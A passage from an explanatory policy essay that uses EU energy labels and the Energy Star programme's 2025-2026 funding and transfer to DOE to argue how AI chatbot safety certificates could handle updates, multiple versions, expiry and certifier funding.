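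If each hazard has its own minimum score, the certifier can raise the one for cyberattacks without reopening the debate about privacy. But the change may be harsher for applicants, because a product that misses the new minimum loses its certificate regardless of its other scores.

### Does an update void the certificate?

Under the EU's energy label law, a product counts as a new model if the manufacturer makes a change that affects the label. The manufacturer must ask customers before installing an update that would worsen the label values of a product already in their homes. For a period that reflects the product's normal lifespan, customers can refuse the update without any avoidable loss of functions.

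Chatbot users rarely have that choice, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer may remove the old version overnight. A certificate should therefore name the exact version that the certifier tested, including the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model. If the developer changes any of them, the new version should have to pass at least a quick check before the developer can advertise it as certified.

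A full test after every small update would be expensive, and Connecticut's pilot calls for reassessment only after a material change. But a developer may not know in advance which changes are material. Suppose the limit is 1 harmful answer in 1,000 and the certified version gives 1 in 2,000. After each update, the certifier could try 1,000 new prompts and order a full test if three or more answers are harmful.

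| Rate of harmful answers after the update | Chance that the quick check leads to a full test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (unchanged) | 1.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 32% |
| 1 in 200 | 88% |

The quick check would catch most large failures, but it would miss two out of three updates that left the chatbot at twice the permitted rate. Ten updates that each raised the rate by 10% might look unimportant individually, but together they would take the chatbot from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 770, which is over the limit. The certifier should therefore compare each new version with the one it certified, not just with the previous one, and repeat the full test from time to time.

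A developer may also offer several versions at once. Computers pose this problem for a planned EU energy label, because buyers can choose different processors, memory and graphics cards. *Labeling the unlabelable* (Sánchez, Rückschloss and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between configurations in measurements of about 250 computers. It discusses basing the label on the average, the least efficient version or the best-selling one. For an AI safety label, the least safe version is the best basis, because an average could hide a dangerous version and people planning an attack would not necessarily use the most popular one.

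A chatbot's certificate needs an expiry date even if the chatbot doesn't change, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, while the federal draft proposes two a year. Six months seems a reasonable starting point for a certificate of behaviour, given how much the FrontierMath scores changed in 14 months, but progress in mathematics is only a rough guide to how quickly safety results go out of date. Certifiers could get better evidence by testing unchanged chatbots against new attacks every few months and recording when they begin to fail.

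The notice period should also depend on the reason for the change. Developers could reasonably get several months to meet a stricter limit on ordinary bad advice. But if someone publishes a reliable way to get weapons instructions from certified chatbots, the certifier should be able to suspend those chatbots' certificates immediately.

### Who kept Energy Star up to date?

Frequent revision requires an organisation with staff, money and authority, and Energy Star nearly lost all three. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed a budget with no EPA funding for the programme, and EPA administrator Lee Zeldin supported privatising it. A letter urging the administration to keep it drew over 1,000 signatories, including appliance makers, builders and local authorities, according to Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026).

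Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that a private company would replace Energy Star if people found the information useful enough, and gave Consumer Reports as an example of private product ratings. But in April 2026 Consumer Reports signed a letter asking Congress to keep funding the government programme, as did ASHRAE (2026), a society of heating and cooling engineers. The letter warned that Energy Star had lost many staff and much of their knowledge.

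In January 2026, Congress secured $33 million for Energy Star, slightly more than EPA received for the programme in 2024 but well below the $44.2 million of 2015, even before inflation. On 3 March, DOE and EPA (2026) agreed that DOE would become the lead agency. The following month, Representative Paul Tonko pointed out that DOE had not requested money for the programme for 2027, and that EPA's budget provided for only one full-time employee to support it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright favoured voluntary labelling but could not immediately say whether DOE wanted the funding, according to Utility Dive's *Congress presses DOE's Wright on Energy Star, permitting reform* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee later proposed about $33 million for 2027, with the money still going through EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

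EPA and DOE finished their transition plan on 28 August. DOE will take over the trademark and the agreements with Canada, Japan and Switzerland, according to ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), and the transfer is due to finish by July 2027.

On 9 November 2026, Energy Star still had its label and its legal basis, and it had been funded for the fiscal year that had just ended. But the Congressional Research Service reported that day that EPA had not worked on updating requirements since early 2025, according to the transition plan. The law requires the agencies to update them regularly. Only officials can raise the requirements, but much of the testing can continue when a government loses interest, because manufacturers pay private laboratories to test their products.

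An out-of-date refrigerator label does limited harm, because the refrigerator still uses less electricity than the law allows. An AI safety certificate based on tests against two-year-old attacks could give people confidence in a chatbot that anyone can now manipulate. A change of government would affect a private certifier less, but one that relied on developers' fees might hesitate to set thresholds those developers could not meet.

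A law could instead make all certificates lapse if nobody has reviewed the threshold for a year. Developers that value their certificates would then have a reason to support a working certifier. If the threshold never changes, they benefit when the certifier is neglected.
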